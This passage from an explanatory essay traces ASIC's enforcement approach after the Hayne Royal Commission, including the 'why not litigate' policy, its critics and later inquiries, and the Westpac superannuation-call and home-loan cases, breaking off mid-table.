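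Separating enforcement staff was a defence against regulatory capture. Officials who deal with a bank every week may give too much weight to its past good conduct, or explain away, even subconsciously, something that would alarm an outsider. Hayne wanted enforcement staff to meet firms only about particular matters, through lawyers and with some formality. The University of Sydney's *Is ASIC the watchdog that no one fears* (2019) called this "back-to-the-future". ASIC had kept its enforcement staff separate until 2008, when its chairman, Tony D'Aloisio, reorganised the agency, partly to stop information from being trapped in silos. Separating them again would bring back that problem, since the people who supervise a bank are also the most likely to notice that something is wrong.

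### The agency Hayne did not propose

Hayne considered the more drastic option of creating a specialist agency for civil enforcement. ASIC would have kept its licensing powers and all its other tools but lost the right to bring civil penalty cases. Once the evidence reached a set threshold, ASIC would have sent a brief to the new agency, which would have decided whether to sue. Australia already divides criminal work between investigators and public prosecutors in roughly this way.

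He saw two main benefits. The agency would develop skill in a fast-growing branch of law, since the bill would add 37 civil penalty provisions to the Corporations Act and 11 to other statutes. And officials with no continuing relationship with the banks would decide which banks to sue.

Hayne held back for two reasons. First, taking such an important tool away from ASIC might affect the rest of its work in ways that nobody had yet studied. One possible effect, based on the enforcement pyramid, is that firms would have less reason to listen to an ASIC official who had to ask another agency to carry out a threat. Second, and more important to Hayne, ASIC had admitted that its culture must change and should have time to show that it could change and that the changes would last.

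The second reason concerns timing, not the merits of the idea. Hayne said as much, recommending close monitoring and further thought about a specialist agency if, over the coming years, ASIC was not "sufficiently enforcing" its laws. He did not say how to measure that. According to the University of Sydney article, such an agency could be useful if it also handled criminal cases.

### What the critics said

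ASIC's defenders thought that Hayne had misjudged what a regulator does outside court. UNSW BusinessThink's *In defence of ASIC* objected that out-of-court enforcement "does not mean capture or weakness", and pointed out that ASIC's own work had brought many of the cases to the Royal Commission's attention. This is fair, since ASIC had found the fees for no service years before Hayne did, but his complaint was about what ASIC did after finding them.

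The legal writers Legg and Speirs asked in LSJ what the new policy did to the enforcement pyramid. If ASIC begins with litigation, it starts near the top, which arguably up-ends the model. Or Hayne may have wanted only to "re-boot" the pyramid by correcting the way ASIC had used it. His text supports both readings. He kept notices for administrative failings, which leaves the lower levels in place for minor matters. But for a serious breach by a large firm, he would have had ASIC go straight to the top, whether or not the firm had ignored milder measures. In ASIC's description of the model, a firm moves up because it fails to respond. Hayne made the level depend on the gravity of the breach, which is a bigger change to the theory than he acknowledged.

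The two sides were closer in practice. In its reply to the interim report, which Commissioner Sean Hughes quoted in a speech, ASIC conceded that strategic regulation works only if the regulator clearly shows that it is willing to use severe sanctions. On that view, a few contested cases against large firms would make ASIC's negotiations in other cases more effective. How many contested cases that would take is an empirical question, and neither ASIC nor Hayne gave a number.

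Another objection was that firms would stop being candid. The Australian Institute of Company Directors later told a Senate inquiry that too blunt an approach may discourage firms from reporting their own breaches and cooperating, according to the Senate Economics References Committee's *Enforcement outcomes and dispute resolution*. Hayne's remark about breach reports strengthens this concern. A compliance officer who knows that her report will be the first evidence used against her employer has a reason to word it cautiously or to delay deciding whether there is a breach to report.

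Hughes (2019), in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*, called a retreat from cooperation illegal, illogical and "highly risky". Firms had a legal duty to report, and since March 2019 they had faced a civil penalty for failing to do so. ASIC would also take early reporting into account when choosing a sanction. According to Hughes, breach reports from financial services licensees had risen by more than 50% in a year and by 99% in two years.

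Those figures are evidence against an immediate collapse in reporting, but they are weaker evidence of candour than Hughes needed. He speculated that firms were disclosing old problems after the Royal Commission, and he conceded that they had become no faster overall at identifying or reporting breaches. Slowness was already a problem in 2018, when ASIC found that the major banks took an average of more than four and a half years to identify an incident that might be a breach, and another 150 days to investigate before telling ASIC. The reports also cover only what firms must disclose, so they would not show whether bankers had become more guarded in informal conversations with ASIC.

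The complaint about delay and cost has better evidence. The Law Council's financial services committee told the Senate inquiry that court cases can end several years after the conduct, and called litigation a "blunt and very costly instrument". It preferred undertakings because ASIC can use them to shape and monitor what a firm does. According to ASIC's own figures, investigation and court proceedings together took five years on average for matters that finished in 2022–23, up from 44 months the previous year.

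Hayne answered that declining to sue does not guarantee a quick resolution either, and that society loses when ASIC passes up a chance to deter other firms. The negotiations with NAB support the first point, while the second again depends on how much a judgment deters. But Hayne's argument is supported by the fact that ASIC pays the whole cost of a test case, while most of the benefit goes to customers of other firms that read the judgment and change their practices. An agency that looks only at its own budget will therefore bring too few such cases.

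ASIC may also lose the cases it brings. Tim L'Estrange and Daniel Moloney, two lawyers at the firm Jones Day, predicted a run of defeats in L'Estrange and Moloney (2019), *Australian Securities and Investments Commission Should Ponder Overseas Failure*. ASIC had just lost a case over Westpac's home loans. Shortly before that, the High Court had rejected, by four judges to three, ASIC's argument that a storekeeper named Kobelt acted unconscionably in giving "book-up", a form of store credit, to mostly Aboriginal customers in remote South Australia. Hughes defended bringing both cases, saying that the law was unclear and that testing it was part of ASIC's role. After Kobelt, ASIC planned to take its remaining concerns about book-up to the government and others. A defeat can therefore be useful in showing Parliament where the law falls short, but the customers whose treatment prompted the case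 have to wait for new legislation, which may never be passed.

L'Estrange and Moloney mainly argued that Britain and the United States had already tried aggressive enforcement after the 2008 financial crisis and given it up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had followed a "broken windows" strategy of pursuing every violation, however small. They wrote that the strategy ended because it diverted resources from more important matters, made firms wary of constructive dialogue and rewarded staff for the number of cases they brought rather than the quality. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had concluded that early detection and quick intervention, such as restricting a product or requiring an independent audit, worked better than higher fines and harsher penalties alone.

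The American comparison is weak, because Hayne did not propose anything like "broken windows". He wanted ASIC to deal with small administrative failings by notice and to save the courts for more serious matters. The two foreign regulators were also easing off after a decade of tough enforcement, while ASIC had brought ten proceedings against major banks in about ten years. The British experience is more relevant, but L'Estrange and Moloney conceded that intervention powers can leave a firm in "regulatory limbo", with slow procedures and a regulator that has a great deal of discretion. A firm in that position might well prefer a judge. In any case, Parliament had just given ASIC a similar power to intervene in the sale of harmful products, and ASIC was consulting on how to first use it when their article appeared.

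Lawyers also saw a conflict with the rule that Australian government bodies must behave as "model litigants", which includes trying to avoid legal proceedings wherever possible. Money Management's *Time for ASIC to end the chest-beating* reported the Law Council's view that a public commitment to "why not litigate" was hard to reconcile with that status. Gadens' *The Model Litigant post the Hayne Royal Commission* (2019) argued that the two are compatible because the phrase is a question, and one acceptable answer is that the dispute could still be resolved another way. This reconciles the two rules in principle, but an agency that gives that answer every time will have returned to its 2017 approach.

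Hughes himself pointed out that shareholders ultimately pay a company's penalty, through lower dividends, while the executives who caused the breach may lose nothing. This may be the most awkward problem for Hayne's theory of deterrence. Hughes concluded that ASIC's primary objective should be to proceed, where appropriate, against the responsible individuals as well as the company, but Recommendation 6.2 does not mention individuals.

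### ASIC adopts the question

ASIC announced its new policy within weeks of the interim report, though it never accepted Hayne's description of the old one. Hughes said that ASIC had not treated agreement as its starting point, and that doing so could never be appropriate. Between mid-October and December 2018, Deputy Chair Daniel Crennan led an internal review of enforcement, which recommended a separate Office of Enforcement. Hayne approved of the idea in general terms but warned that revised policies would matter only if they changed what ASIC did. He noted that ASIC's old policies had been orthodox and had never prevented it from taking much stronger steps.

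By August 2019 the office existed, under a committee that Crennan chaired. It centralised decisions about cases, controlled the resources for them and kept enforcement teams apart from routine dealings with firms. Meanwhile ASIC was placing other staff inside the four major banks and AMP. Between October 2018 and June 2019 these supervisors spent more than 119 days on site and met 425 bank employees. This strengthened Hayne's case for keeping enforcement separate, because part of ASIC now knew the banks far better than before.

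ASIC also reworded the question. Hughes explained that it would ask "why not litigate?" once it was satisfied that a breach was more likely than not and that the facts showed that pursuing the matter would be in the public interest. Under the rule in the interim report, a regulator that can make out a case must ask why it would *not* be in the public interest to sue. Hayne thus presumed in favour of a suit, whereas ASIC would already have made much of the decision before it asked the question, because it first had to find that the public interest favoured action. "Pursuing the matter" may have meant something broader than going to court, which would make the two tests more alike. Hughes compared the task to that of the federal prosecutor, whose list of public interest factors has more than 20 items, and he stressed that ASIC was not adopting a policy of "litigate first" or "litigate everything".

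The government provided $404 million over four years. In the year to June 2019, ASIC's enforcement investigations rose by 20%, and those involving the six largest financial groups by 51%. Crennan spoke of taking up to 50 matters to court. ASIC was giving priority to 13 matters referred by the Royal Commission and 30 of the Commission's case studies. By the end of August 2019, it had started proceedings over only three of them and sent two more to the federal prosecutor.

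### "No mantra"

In June 2021 ASIC's new chair, Joseph Longo, told a parliamentary committee that the question "Why not litigate?" had been useful but that "no mantra is ever going to capture the subtlety" of enforcement. He said ASIC could not investigate everything, had to judge whether the risk and cost of each suit were justified, and might occasionally return to undertakings. His deputy, Sarah Court, described litigation as one of several tools, along with infringement notices. Kendell (2021), in *ASIC pumps the brakes on 'why not litigate'*, connected the change to the rising levies that firms pay to fund ASIC.

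Most of what Longo said is compatible with Recommendation 6.2. Hayne had also said that deciding whether to sue takes skill and judgment, and had allowed for settlements. But Hayne's rule made litigation the default, so an official who wanted to settle had to explain why. Under Court's approach, officials would choose whichever tool made efficient and timely use of resources, and suing a major bank rarely looks efficient compared with issuing a notice that the bank will pay within a month.

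On 26 August 2021 the government published a new statement of expectations for ASIC. McInnes, Krechman and colleagues (2021), in *ASIC's new Corporate Plan*, compared it with the 2018 version, which said that a key role of ASIC was to make it less likely that misconduct would cost consumers money. In the new statement, the government asked for "well targeted and proportionate" supervision and enforcement, lower regulatory costs and support for the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic. ASIC promised in reply to use its powers in a "targeted and proportionate way". Its corporate plan for 2021–25 left out "why not litigate" and created a unit to reduce the burden of regulation.

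The government's statement cannot be the whole explanation, because Longo and Court had spoken two months earlier. But ASIC's leaders and the government evidently agreed. Ashurst's *The Evolution of ASICs Enforcement Approach* (2021) described how ASIC moved from negotiating outcomes to "why not litigate?" and then to "express investigations" within a few years. Hayne had wanted ASIC to show that its changes were durable, but at least the slogan did not last.

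It is harder to say whether ASIC's practice changed as much as its language. Civil penalties in its cases rose from $30,000 in 2011–12 to $185.4 million in 2022–23, after ASIC had dropped the phrase. But cases take five years on average, so much of the later sum must have come from investigations that ASIC opened before 2021, and it reflects Hayne's policy at least as much as Longo's. ASIC also referred 52% fewer criminal matters to the federal prosecutor in 2022–23 than in 2018–19.

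### The Senate inquiry of 2024

The Senate Economics References Committee, led by opposition senator Andrew Bragg, spent almost two years examining ASIC's investigations and enforcement. Its July 2024 report, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission investigation and enforcement*, concluded that ASIC had "comprehensively failed" in its role, and made 11 recommendations.

The committee wanted regulators to give priority to litigating all serious suspected breaches of corporations law, particularly where consumers had lost money or could have. Hayne's Recommendation 6.2 was less blunt, asking ASIC to consider going to court over any contravention but allowing it to decide against. Allan Fels, a former head of the competition regulator, had urged something similar to the committee's position, telling it that a regulator seeking the best return on its resources will drift towards small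 cases because they are easy to win. Another witness, Andy Schmulow, cited research that fits that suspicion. Over ten years, prosecutors had brought 715 cases under the Corporations Act and the ASIC Act using only 86 of more than 900 available sections.

The committee was less persuasive in its headline comparison of 17,503 reports of misconduct in 2022–23 with the 32 people who faced criminal charges that year as a result of ASIC's work. A report is only an allegation, and charges usually follow years later, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many good cases ASIC turned down. Longo rejected the description of ASIC as weak, citing more than 125 criminal actions, 92 convictions and 39 prison sentences over three years.

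The case of Dixon Advisory, a collapsed advice firm, showed that going to court does not satisfy everyone either. ASIC sued the company and agreed with it on a penalty of $7.2 million. Clients settled a class action for at least $16 million, which the judge called very small compared with their losses. ASIC took no action against many of the firm's former directors. Peake (2020), in *Testing the Regulator's Priorities*, had already asked whether ASIC should put punishing wrongdoers or compensating victims first. Hayne had denied that ASIC needed to choose, but when a firm has little money left, paying a penalty to the state may reduce what its customers receive.

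The committee also urged the government to consider splitting ASIC into a companies regulator and a financial conduct authority. Each new body would still regulate firms and decide whether to sue them, as ASIC does, whereas Hayne's specialist agency would have separated the decision to sue from everyday regulation. The split would address the breadth of ASIC's remit, which Hayne had considered and rejected as the cause of the problem.

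Government senators on the committee dissociated themselves from the report. One of them, Jess Walsh, complained in *ASIC report a missed opportunity* that they had been given only 24 hours to review it and that it reduced complex evidence to a "headline grab". Ford (2024) reported the same dispute over Bragg's motives in *'Not a capable regulator'*.

The formal reply took almost 26 months. The Australian Government's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission report* (2026) dates it to 27 August 2026. The committee had recommended that an independent assessment body review ASIC every two years, but Parliament had already set the interval at five years in a law of December 2025. The Australian Government argued that less frequent reviews could be more thorough and would give the regulators time to act on the findings. Hayne had made close monitoring of ASIC's progress the condition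 for leaving its litigation powers alone, and such monitoring is harder with reviews five years apart.

The Australian Government (2026) also described ASIC's approach to enforcement as "active and targeted" in its reply to a different inquiry that year, almost exactly the words Longo had used five years before. ASIC later reported a record $830 million in civil penalties for 2025–26 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC posts record $830m in penalties in strongest enforcement year yet*). Two months after that, the Senate opened another inquiry into banks' failures with offset accounts, which reduce the interest a customer pays on a home loan. The inquiry would also examine whether ASIC was imposing adequate consequences when consumers were harmed (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Senate launches inquiry into bank offset failures, ASIC flaws*).

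## Westpac's superannuation calls: courts interpret "efficiently, honestly and fairly"

Hayne wanted judges to say what the law required of financial firms, and ASIC already had a suitable case before his inquiry began. On 22 December 2016 (ASIC, *Westpac subsidiaries Federal Court decision*, 2019), it sued two Westpac subsidiaries over telephone calls that encouraged customers to move their superannuation into Westpac's funds. The litigation lasted more than four and a half years and went to the High Court. ASIC won, but the three appeal judges who discussed the broad "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty did not settle whether the three adverbs set one standard or three.

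### The calls

An Australian who changes jobs can easily end up with several superannuation accounts and pay fees on all of them. Combining them is often sensible, but the customer has to choose which one to keep. Suppose somebody has $20,000 in a fund that charges 1.5% a year and $40,000 in another that charges 0.5%, so she pays $500 a year in total. If she moves everything into the first fund, her fees rise to $900 a year, even though she has only one account.

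Between May 2013 and September 2016, a Westpac sales group called the Super Activation Team spoke to about 95,682 fund members, according to the Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Securities Administration Limited* (2021). Westpac first wrote to members offering a free search for accounts they held elsewhere, then telephoned them. The campaign brought in almost $650 million, according to the High Court of Australia's *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021).

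The callers followed a set structure. They first warned that the discussion was general and would not take the customer's personal needs into account. They then asked what the customer saw as the main benefits of combining accounts. When the customer mentioned lower fees or convenience, the caller replied that other customers gave the same reasons, a sales technique known as "social proofing". Finally, the caller offered to arrange the transfer during the call. One caller told a customer that Westpac needed only a tax file number.

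Westpac knew that the choice was not so simple. It trained its callers to say that customers "could potentially" save on fees, not that they would. Its training slides had a model answer for customers who asked whether to move, in which the caller declined to advise and explained that a qualified adviser would consider things such as termination fees and lost insurance. Justice Jagot, one of the appeal judges, observed that lost insurance was the only item on that list to come up in the calls before the court.

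Westpac was careful because its licences covered only "general advice". Under the Corporations Act, advice is "personal" if the adviser has considered at least one of the customer's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the adviser to have done so. Personal advice carries heavier obligations, including giving the customer a written statement of the advice and acting in their best interests. If the calls contained personal advice, Westpac had broken its licence conditions and met none of those obligations.

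### What each court decided

ASIC based its case on 15 customers. In December 2018 the trial judge found that Westpac had recommended the transfers but that the advice was general. The second finding defeated the claim that Westpac had failed to act in the customers' best interests, the only claim that could lead to a penalty.

The judge still found a breach of the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty. The callers had recommended a transfer without telling customers what a prudent person would want to check. They had reassured them with other customers' opinions, which were not a sound basis for the decision. They had made the transfer seem obvious when it might not have been, and had presented themselves as helping while pursuing Westpac's interests. She did not think any of this was dishonest.

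Both sides appealed, and in October 2019 the Full Court, a three-judge appeal bench of the Federal Court, decided for ASIC. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investment Commission v Westpac Securities Administration Limited* (2019) holds that the advice to 14 of the 15 customers was personal. If a bank asks what you want from your superannuation, agrees with your answer and then recommends a transfer, you might reasonably expect it to have considered what you said.

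All three judges also found a breach of the broad duty, in slightly different terms. Chief Justice Allsop saw "calculated sharpness" in a campaign that pressed people to decide on general advice when they could decide prudently only with personal advice. He compared the insistence on closing the deal by telephone to not letting a customer out of the showroom. Justice Jagot called it "systemic sharp practice". Justice O'Bryan emphasised that Westpac knew the decision was important and complicated, knew that its customers assumed otherwise, and designed the calls to reinforce their mistake.

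ASIC had never claimed that Westpac's general advice warning was defective, but Allsop held that reciting it could not stop the conduct from being unfair. On this view, a firm can comply with a detailed rule and still breach the broad duty in the same conversation. This is probably the judgment's most useful point for a regulator, because a firm with good lawyers can usually comply with the detailed rule.

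ASIC nearly lost the finding of breach because of how it had pleaded its case. Allsop and O'Bryan agreed with Westpac that ASIC had alleged a breach of the broad duty only on the basis that the advice was personal, so the trial judge, who had decided it was general, should not have found a breach. The finding survived because the appeal judges held that the advice was personal. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the same sales campaign would have breached the duty if it had contained only general advice. Allsop thought such a campaign could hardly be fair, and Jagot would have upheld the trial judge's finding even if the advice had been general.

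In February 2021 the High Court unanimously dismissed another appeal by Westpac. Four of the five judges wrote that Westpac's marketing was likely to make customers think the recommendation suited them, so "it can hardly complain that it succeeded". But the appeal concerned only the meaning of personal advice. Westpac had accepted that if the advice was personal, it had breached the broad duty too, so the High Court had no reason to interpret "efficiently, honestly and fairly".

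| | Trial judge, December 2018 | Full Court, October 2019 | High Court, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the advice personal? | No | Yes, for 14 of 15 customers | Yes |
| Did Westpac breach the broad duty? | Yes | Yes | Conceded if the advice was personal |
| One standard or three duties? | Not argued | Left open; O'Bryan favoured three | Not considered |

In August 2021 Justice O'Bryan ordered the two companies to pay $10.5 million, or $750,000 for each of the 14 customers. Westpac did not oppose the amount. The whole sum was for failing to act in the customers' best interests.

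O'Bryan repeated the principle that a penalty should not be an acceptable cost of doing business. This penalty probably failed that test. It was 1.6% of the money the campaign attracted, so a fund charging 1% a year on that money would earn it back in under two years. The judge could not have imposed a much larger penalty, because the maximum was $1 million per contravention and ASIC had sued over only 15 customers. Proving more calls would have been laborious, as ASIC's particulars for those customers already ran to 68 pages.

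Under the broad duty, a regulator can avoid this problem by challenging the script and the training instead of proving the case one call at a time. The trial judge's finding on the duty covered the campaign generally as well as the 15 customers, but at that time the court could only make a declaration.

### One standard or three duties

The older reading comes from *Story v National Companies and Securities Commission*, a 1988 decision of the Supreme Court of New South Wales about an earlier licensing law. Justice Young thought that nobody could fully pursue efficiency, honesty and fairness as separate goals. He gave the example of a police officer who shot every suspect, which would save time on trials but be unfair. Justice Young therefore read the words as a single standard, under which a person works efficiently with due regard to honesty and fairness, and likewise for the other two.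 Lawyers call this the "compendious" reading.

O'Bryan had "considerable reservations" about reading the phrase as a single standard. The police officer example is a problem only if "efficient" means quick or cheap. If it means competent, a firm can be efficient, honest and fair at once, and the ordinary reading of the section requires it to be all three. He would have recognised three concurrent duties, but neither side had argued the point, and Allsop expressly reserved it for a case in which it was argued.

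A superannuation fund might have honest staff who treat every family alike but take a year to pay death benefits because they keep losing the forms. If the section creates three duties, ASIC has to prove that the service fell below a reasonable standard of competence and that the fund had not done what was necessary to prevent this. The fund's honesty and fairness are irrelevant. If the section creates one standard, ASIC has to persuade the judge that the service as a whole fell short, and the fund can cite its honesty and fairness in its defence.

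The difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Allsop thought that even if the single standard is correct, deliberate and carefully planned unfairness may be enough for a breach without any dishonesty. Mallesons' *How the general "efficiently, honestly and fairly" obligation has adapted* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that courts have found breaches after identifying only failures of efficiency and fairness. No judge seems to have cleared a firm on the ground that it was incompetent and unfair but not dishonest.

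Westpac also argued that only serious misconduct could breach the duty. It relied on *Camelot Derivatives*, a 2012 case in which Justice Foster agreed that the phrase implies "sound ethical values and judgment" as well as competence. The appeal judges answered that Westpac's conduct was serious enough. Allsop left open whether ASIC must prove some ethical failing in addition to unfairness, so a firm accused of an honest but unfair practice may still be able to argue that unfairness alone does not breach the duty.

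Lawyers for financial firms took the 2019 judgment seriously. Herbert Smith Freehills' *To infinity and beyond the fairness doctrine* (2019) called the judgment's implications "far-reaching", and the firm's *Regulatory rinkles efficiently honestly and fairly part 2* (2020) said there was good reason to doubt that *Story* was still the law.

Justice Beach had already returned to the older reading in February 2020, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v AGM Markets Pty Ltd* (2020), a case about companies that sold high-risk derivatives to ordinary investors. According to ASIC's *OTC derivative issuer AGM Markets engaged in unconscionable conduct* (2020), he found that the companies had misled clients, including about the risks and likely profits, and that AGM had breached the broad duty. In a passage quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills' *The fairness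 doctrine a return to the status quo* (2020), he reasoned that no majority of the Full Court had rejected reading the phrase as a single standard, so he was bound by the earlier decisions of single judges unless he thought them plainly wrong, and he did not.

Beach also objected to reading "fairly" in isolation and only in the investor's favour, because he thought fairness takes the firm's position into account as well. He was wary of Allsop's suggestion that the duty enforces "social and commercial norms". He did not deny that it may incorporate some of them, but he thought reasonable minds could differ about where to ground such a "free-floating concept". Relying on community norms lets the duty grow as expectations of banks rise, but a bank may reasonably object that those norms were not set out anywhere before it broke them.

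### Breaking another law, and being perfect

*AGM Markets* settled, at least among single judges, that a firm can breach the duty without breaking any other law, because the statutory standard is itself the source of the obligation. Justice Downes adopted this view in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2022). ASIC lost that case completely, and the judge ordered it to pay the bank's costs.

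The Commonwealth Bank had promised to waive a monthly account fee of $4 to $6 for some customers, such as students and people who deposited enough each month. Between June 2010 and September 2019 it wrongly charged the fee at least seven million times, to about 966,000 customers. The total was around $48 million, or roughly $50 per customer. The bank refunded customers, or gave the money to charity where it could not reach them.

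ASIC argued that the bank's systems were inadequate. When the judge asked what "adequate" meant, ASIC's barrister said that the systems had to apply the waiver every time. When she asked, he confirmed that he was arguing for a 100% success rate.

Justice Derrington had rejected much the same argument in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank Limited* (2022), over wrongly charged fees for regular payments. The duty demands high standards of commercial morality, he wrote, but not "absolute perfection". A bank may need systems that prevent systemic overcharging without having to prevent every overcharge. The court still found that NAB had contravened section 912A(1), so a firm can breach the duty even though it does not require perfection. Mallesons cites the judgment for the point that how a firm compensates customers after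 an error can be relevant to whether it provided the service properly.

Downes agreed that the law requires a reasonable standard of performance. She noted that the Commonwealth Bank had correctly waived the fee about 610 million times, so the error rate was about 1%. The word "ensure" refers to the steps a firm takes before anything goes wrong, and an error does not by itself show that the bank had neglected a necessary step. ASIC had to identify what the bank should have done and did not do, but it brought no expert evidence and no comparison with other banks. The bank's witness testified, without challenge, that the 29 groups of errors in the case had different causes and that checking every kind of waiver was not possible.

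A 1% average error rate across hundreds of millions of transactions can hide a complete failure for a small group. If a coding mistake caused every apprentice to be wrongly charged for five years, the overall rate would barely change. But ASIC would have had to prove such a failure, and it chose instead to argue that no error should ever occur. It did not allege that the bank was too slow to detect and correct its errors, although the bank's own letters were some evidence that it was.

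Those letters also cast doubt on Hayne's prediction that ASIC could often begin a case with the firm's own breach report. In June 2019 the Commonwealth Bank had reported a significant breach of the broad duty and acknowledged that it had lacked "appropriate compliance measures". Downes refused to admit this as evidence of the facts. She reasoned that "appropriate" was a legal conclusion and that the bank had not said what standard it was using. A breach report can still prove what happened, but the bank's acknowledgement did not help ASIC show that its conduct was inadequate.

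An earlier judgment against the same bank seemed to help ASIC. In it, Justice Beach had written that there was "little doubt" the bank had breached the duty by overcharging. Downes gave this no weight, partly because the facts were different and partly because ASIC and the bank had agreed on the facts and their legal effect, so Beach had not needed to decide a dispute. Taking a firm to court therefore does not always clarify the law as Hayne hoped, because a judgment may be of little use against the next firm if the parties agreed on the breach beforehand.

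Soljo, Campbell and colleagues, lawyers at Allens, welcomed the decision and described the courts' approach in contested cases as "pragmatic". Their firm had acted for Westpac over the superannuation calls, so their approval is unsurprising, but the description is fair. The court condemned Westpac for a sales method it had designed with care, while the Commonwealth Bank escaped liability for mistakes it fixed when it found them. Poor preparation also had much to do with ASIC's defeat in the Commonwealth Bank case, because ASIC had not followed Hayne's advice to work out exactly what a firm did wrong before suing it.

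### The newest cases

Later judgments have extended the duty to more of firms' activities without changing these principles. Mallesons reports that a 2025 decision about AustralianSuper again required a reasonable standard, not perfection. In another 2025 case against United Super, the court held that a licensed firm remains responsible for work it hands to a contractor. Courts have also found breaches in poor refund programmes, slow handling of death benefits and insurance claims, and weak protection against cyber attacks.

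In May 2026 the Federal Court ordered Westpac to pay $26 million in a case involving section 912A(1)(a). The contraventions had affected vulnerable customers, and some had caused irreparable harm. Westpac had cooperated and compensated the customers. The court also ordered a press release about the case.

None of this has resolved the disagreement between *Story* and O'Bryan. Mallesons still described it as open in 2026, explaining that in many of the successful cases the parties agreed on the facts and consented to the orders, so judges have rarely had to decide the scope of the duty. That explanation fits the Commonwealth Bank case.

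### Hayne's norms and the proposal to reword the duty

A legislature could settle the question without waiting for a test case. Hayne's final report reduced financial services law to six basic norms. A firm should obey the law, not mislead or deceive, act fairly, provide services that are fit for purpose, deliver them with reasonable care and skill, and act in the best interests of anyone it acts for. He thought existing law already reflected all six, but a mass of detailed rules and exceptions obscured them. In Recommendation 7.4, he therefore asked that legislation expressly state, as far as possible, which fundamental norm each set of detailed rules was meant to serve.

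Westpac's calls illustrate the problem Hayne had in mind. The company built a campaign around the boundary between two statutory definitions and trained its staff not to cross it. If the Act had stated that the boundary existed to protect informed decisions, that plan might have looked riskier. Herbert Smith Freehills read the Full Court's judgment as a practical application of the six norms, which probably gives Hayne too much credit. The judges relied on the wording and purposes of the Act, and Westpac had made the calls years before he wrote.

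In 2020 the government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission, a federal body that recommends changes to legislation, to find ways to simplify corporate and financial services law. In a November 2021 interim report, the Law Reform Commission proposed rewording section 912A(1)(a) to put the three adverbs in separate paragraphs, replace "efficiently" with "professionally", and add a note with examples of conduct that is not fair.

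Separate paragraphs would in effect have adopted O'Bryan's reading. The new word, "professionally", would have removed the conflict that troubled Justice Young, because a police officer who shoots suspects is not behaving professionally. The note is harder to judge. Its examples would have given firms some of the warning that a bare standard lacks, but a firm may treat anything missing from a list of examples as permitted. Allsop had cautioned against a similar risk in 2019, that judges' descriptions of particular conduct would harden into rules. Parliament has not made the change, and the section that Mallesons quotes in 2026 still requires services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", in a single phrase.

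## Westpac's home loans: a settlement refused and a case lost

While the superannuation case was on its way to the High Court, ASIC was suing Westpac over how the bank decided whether customers could afford their home loans. The *National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009* has its own version of the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty, but ASIC relied on a more specific duty, which requires a lender to assess whether a loan will be unsuitable for the customer before making it. Breach of this duty already carried a civil penalty, unlike breach of section 912A(1)(a). Applying it still required judgment, because the Act did not say how to carry out the assessment.

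The lender must first make reasonable inquiries about the customer's finances and take reasonable steps to verify them. It must then assess the loan as unsuitable if the customer would probably be unable to make the repayments, or could make them only with "substantial hardship". Another section prohibits unsuitable loans. A lender can therefore break the law by making an affordable loan without the required assessment, and ASIC claimed that Westpac had done so 261,987 times.

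### The benchmark and the declared expenses

Between December 2011 and March 2015, Westpac's automated system conditionally approved all of those loans without sending them to a credit officer. Justice Perram (2019), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)*, described how it worked. The system applied more than 200 rules to each application, including a "Serviceability Rule" that calculated:

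monthly surplus = income − (loan repayments + other commitments + living expenses + buffer)

The buffer allowed for rises in interest rates. For other commitments, such as rent and credit cards, Westpac used the customer's own details. Customers also declared their living expenses, from groceries to gym memberships, but in this calculation Westpac instead used the Household Expenditure Measure, a benchmark based on a national survey. The benchmark adds median spending on basics, such as groceries and utilities, to the 25th percentile of spending on things like restaurant meals and domestic holidays. It leaves out jewellery and overseas travel. Westpac's version varied with customers' location and family size, but not with their income.

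The declared expenses did count in a different rule. If they exceeded 70% of the customer's after-tax income, the system sent the application to a credit officer.

In an example with invented numbers, a loan applicant takes home $8,000 a month and declares living expenses of $4,000, while the benchmark for a household like hers is $2,800.

| | Using the benchmark | Using her declared expenses |
|---|---|---|
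| Income | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Loan repayments, including buffer | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Other commitments | $300 | $300 |
| Living expenses | $2,800 | $4,000 |
| Result | $400 surplus | $800 shortfall |

Westpac's system would have used the first column and conditionally approved the loan. If it had used the second, it would have sent her application to a credit officer, because the rule allowed a shortfall of no more than $400, or none if she needed mortgage insurance. The 70% rule would not have prevented the approval either, since her declared expenses are only half her income.

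ASIC argued that Westpac had to consider the customer's own expenses in some way when deciding whether she could afford the loan, and that otherwise it had assessed a typical household instead of her. ASIC accepted that banks could use the benchmark, and it did not argue that Westpac had to refuse this loan or even put the $4,000 into the formula.

### The settlement Justice Perram refused

ASIC sued on 1 March 2017. According to Mitchell (2018), in *Westpac to pay $35m over responsible lending breaches*, a three-week trial was due to start on 3 September 2018, but the next day ASIC announced that Westpac had admitted breaching the Act and agreed to pay $35 million. A government statement published by Treasury (2018) said the sum was nearly double the previous record under the credit statute and that ASIC had "successfully held Westpac to account".

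The penalty still needed a judge's approval, since a court must decide for itself whether an agreed penalty is appropriate. Nobody in court opposed the deal, so Perram appointed two independent barristers to help him examine it. In November 2018 he refused to approve it.

The main problem was that ASIC and Westpac had agreed that there was a breach but not on what it was. Justice Perram (2018), in *Australian Securities & Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation*, pointed out that a lender breaches the section by making a loan without a proper assessment, and that using a benchmark cannot breach it. The declaration therefore had to identify the loans. The proposed declaration identified none, and he observed that it could equally have described a bank that made two loans, 50,000 loans or no loans.

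The omission was deliberate, because the two sides disagreed about what the Act required. ASIC thought Westpac had broken the law every time it left the declared expenses out of the assessment. Westpac thought it had to consider them only where they rationally affected the answer.

| Declared living expenses | Loans | Effect of using them instead of the benchmark | Breach on ASIC's reading? | Breach on Westpac's reading? |
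|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the benchmark | 211,937 | A more favourable result for the customer | Yes | No |
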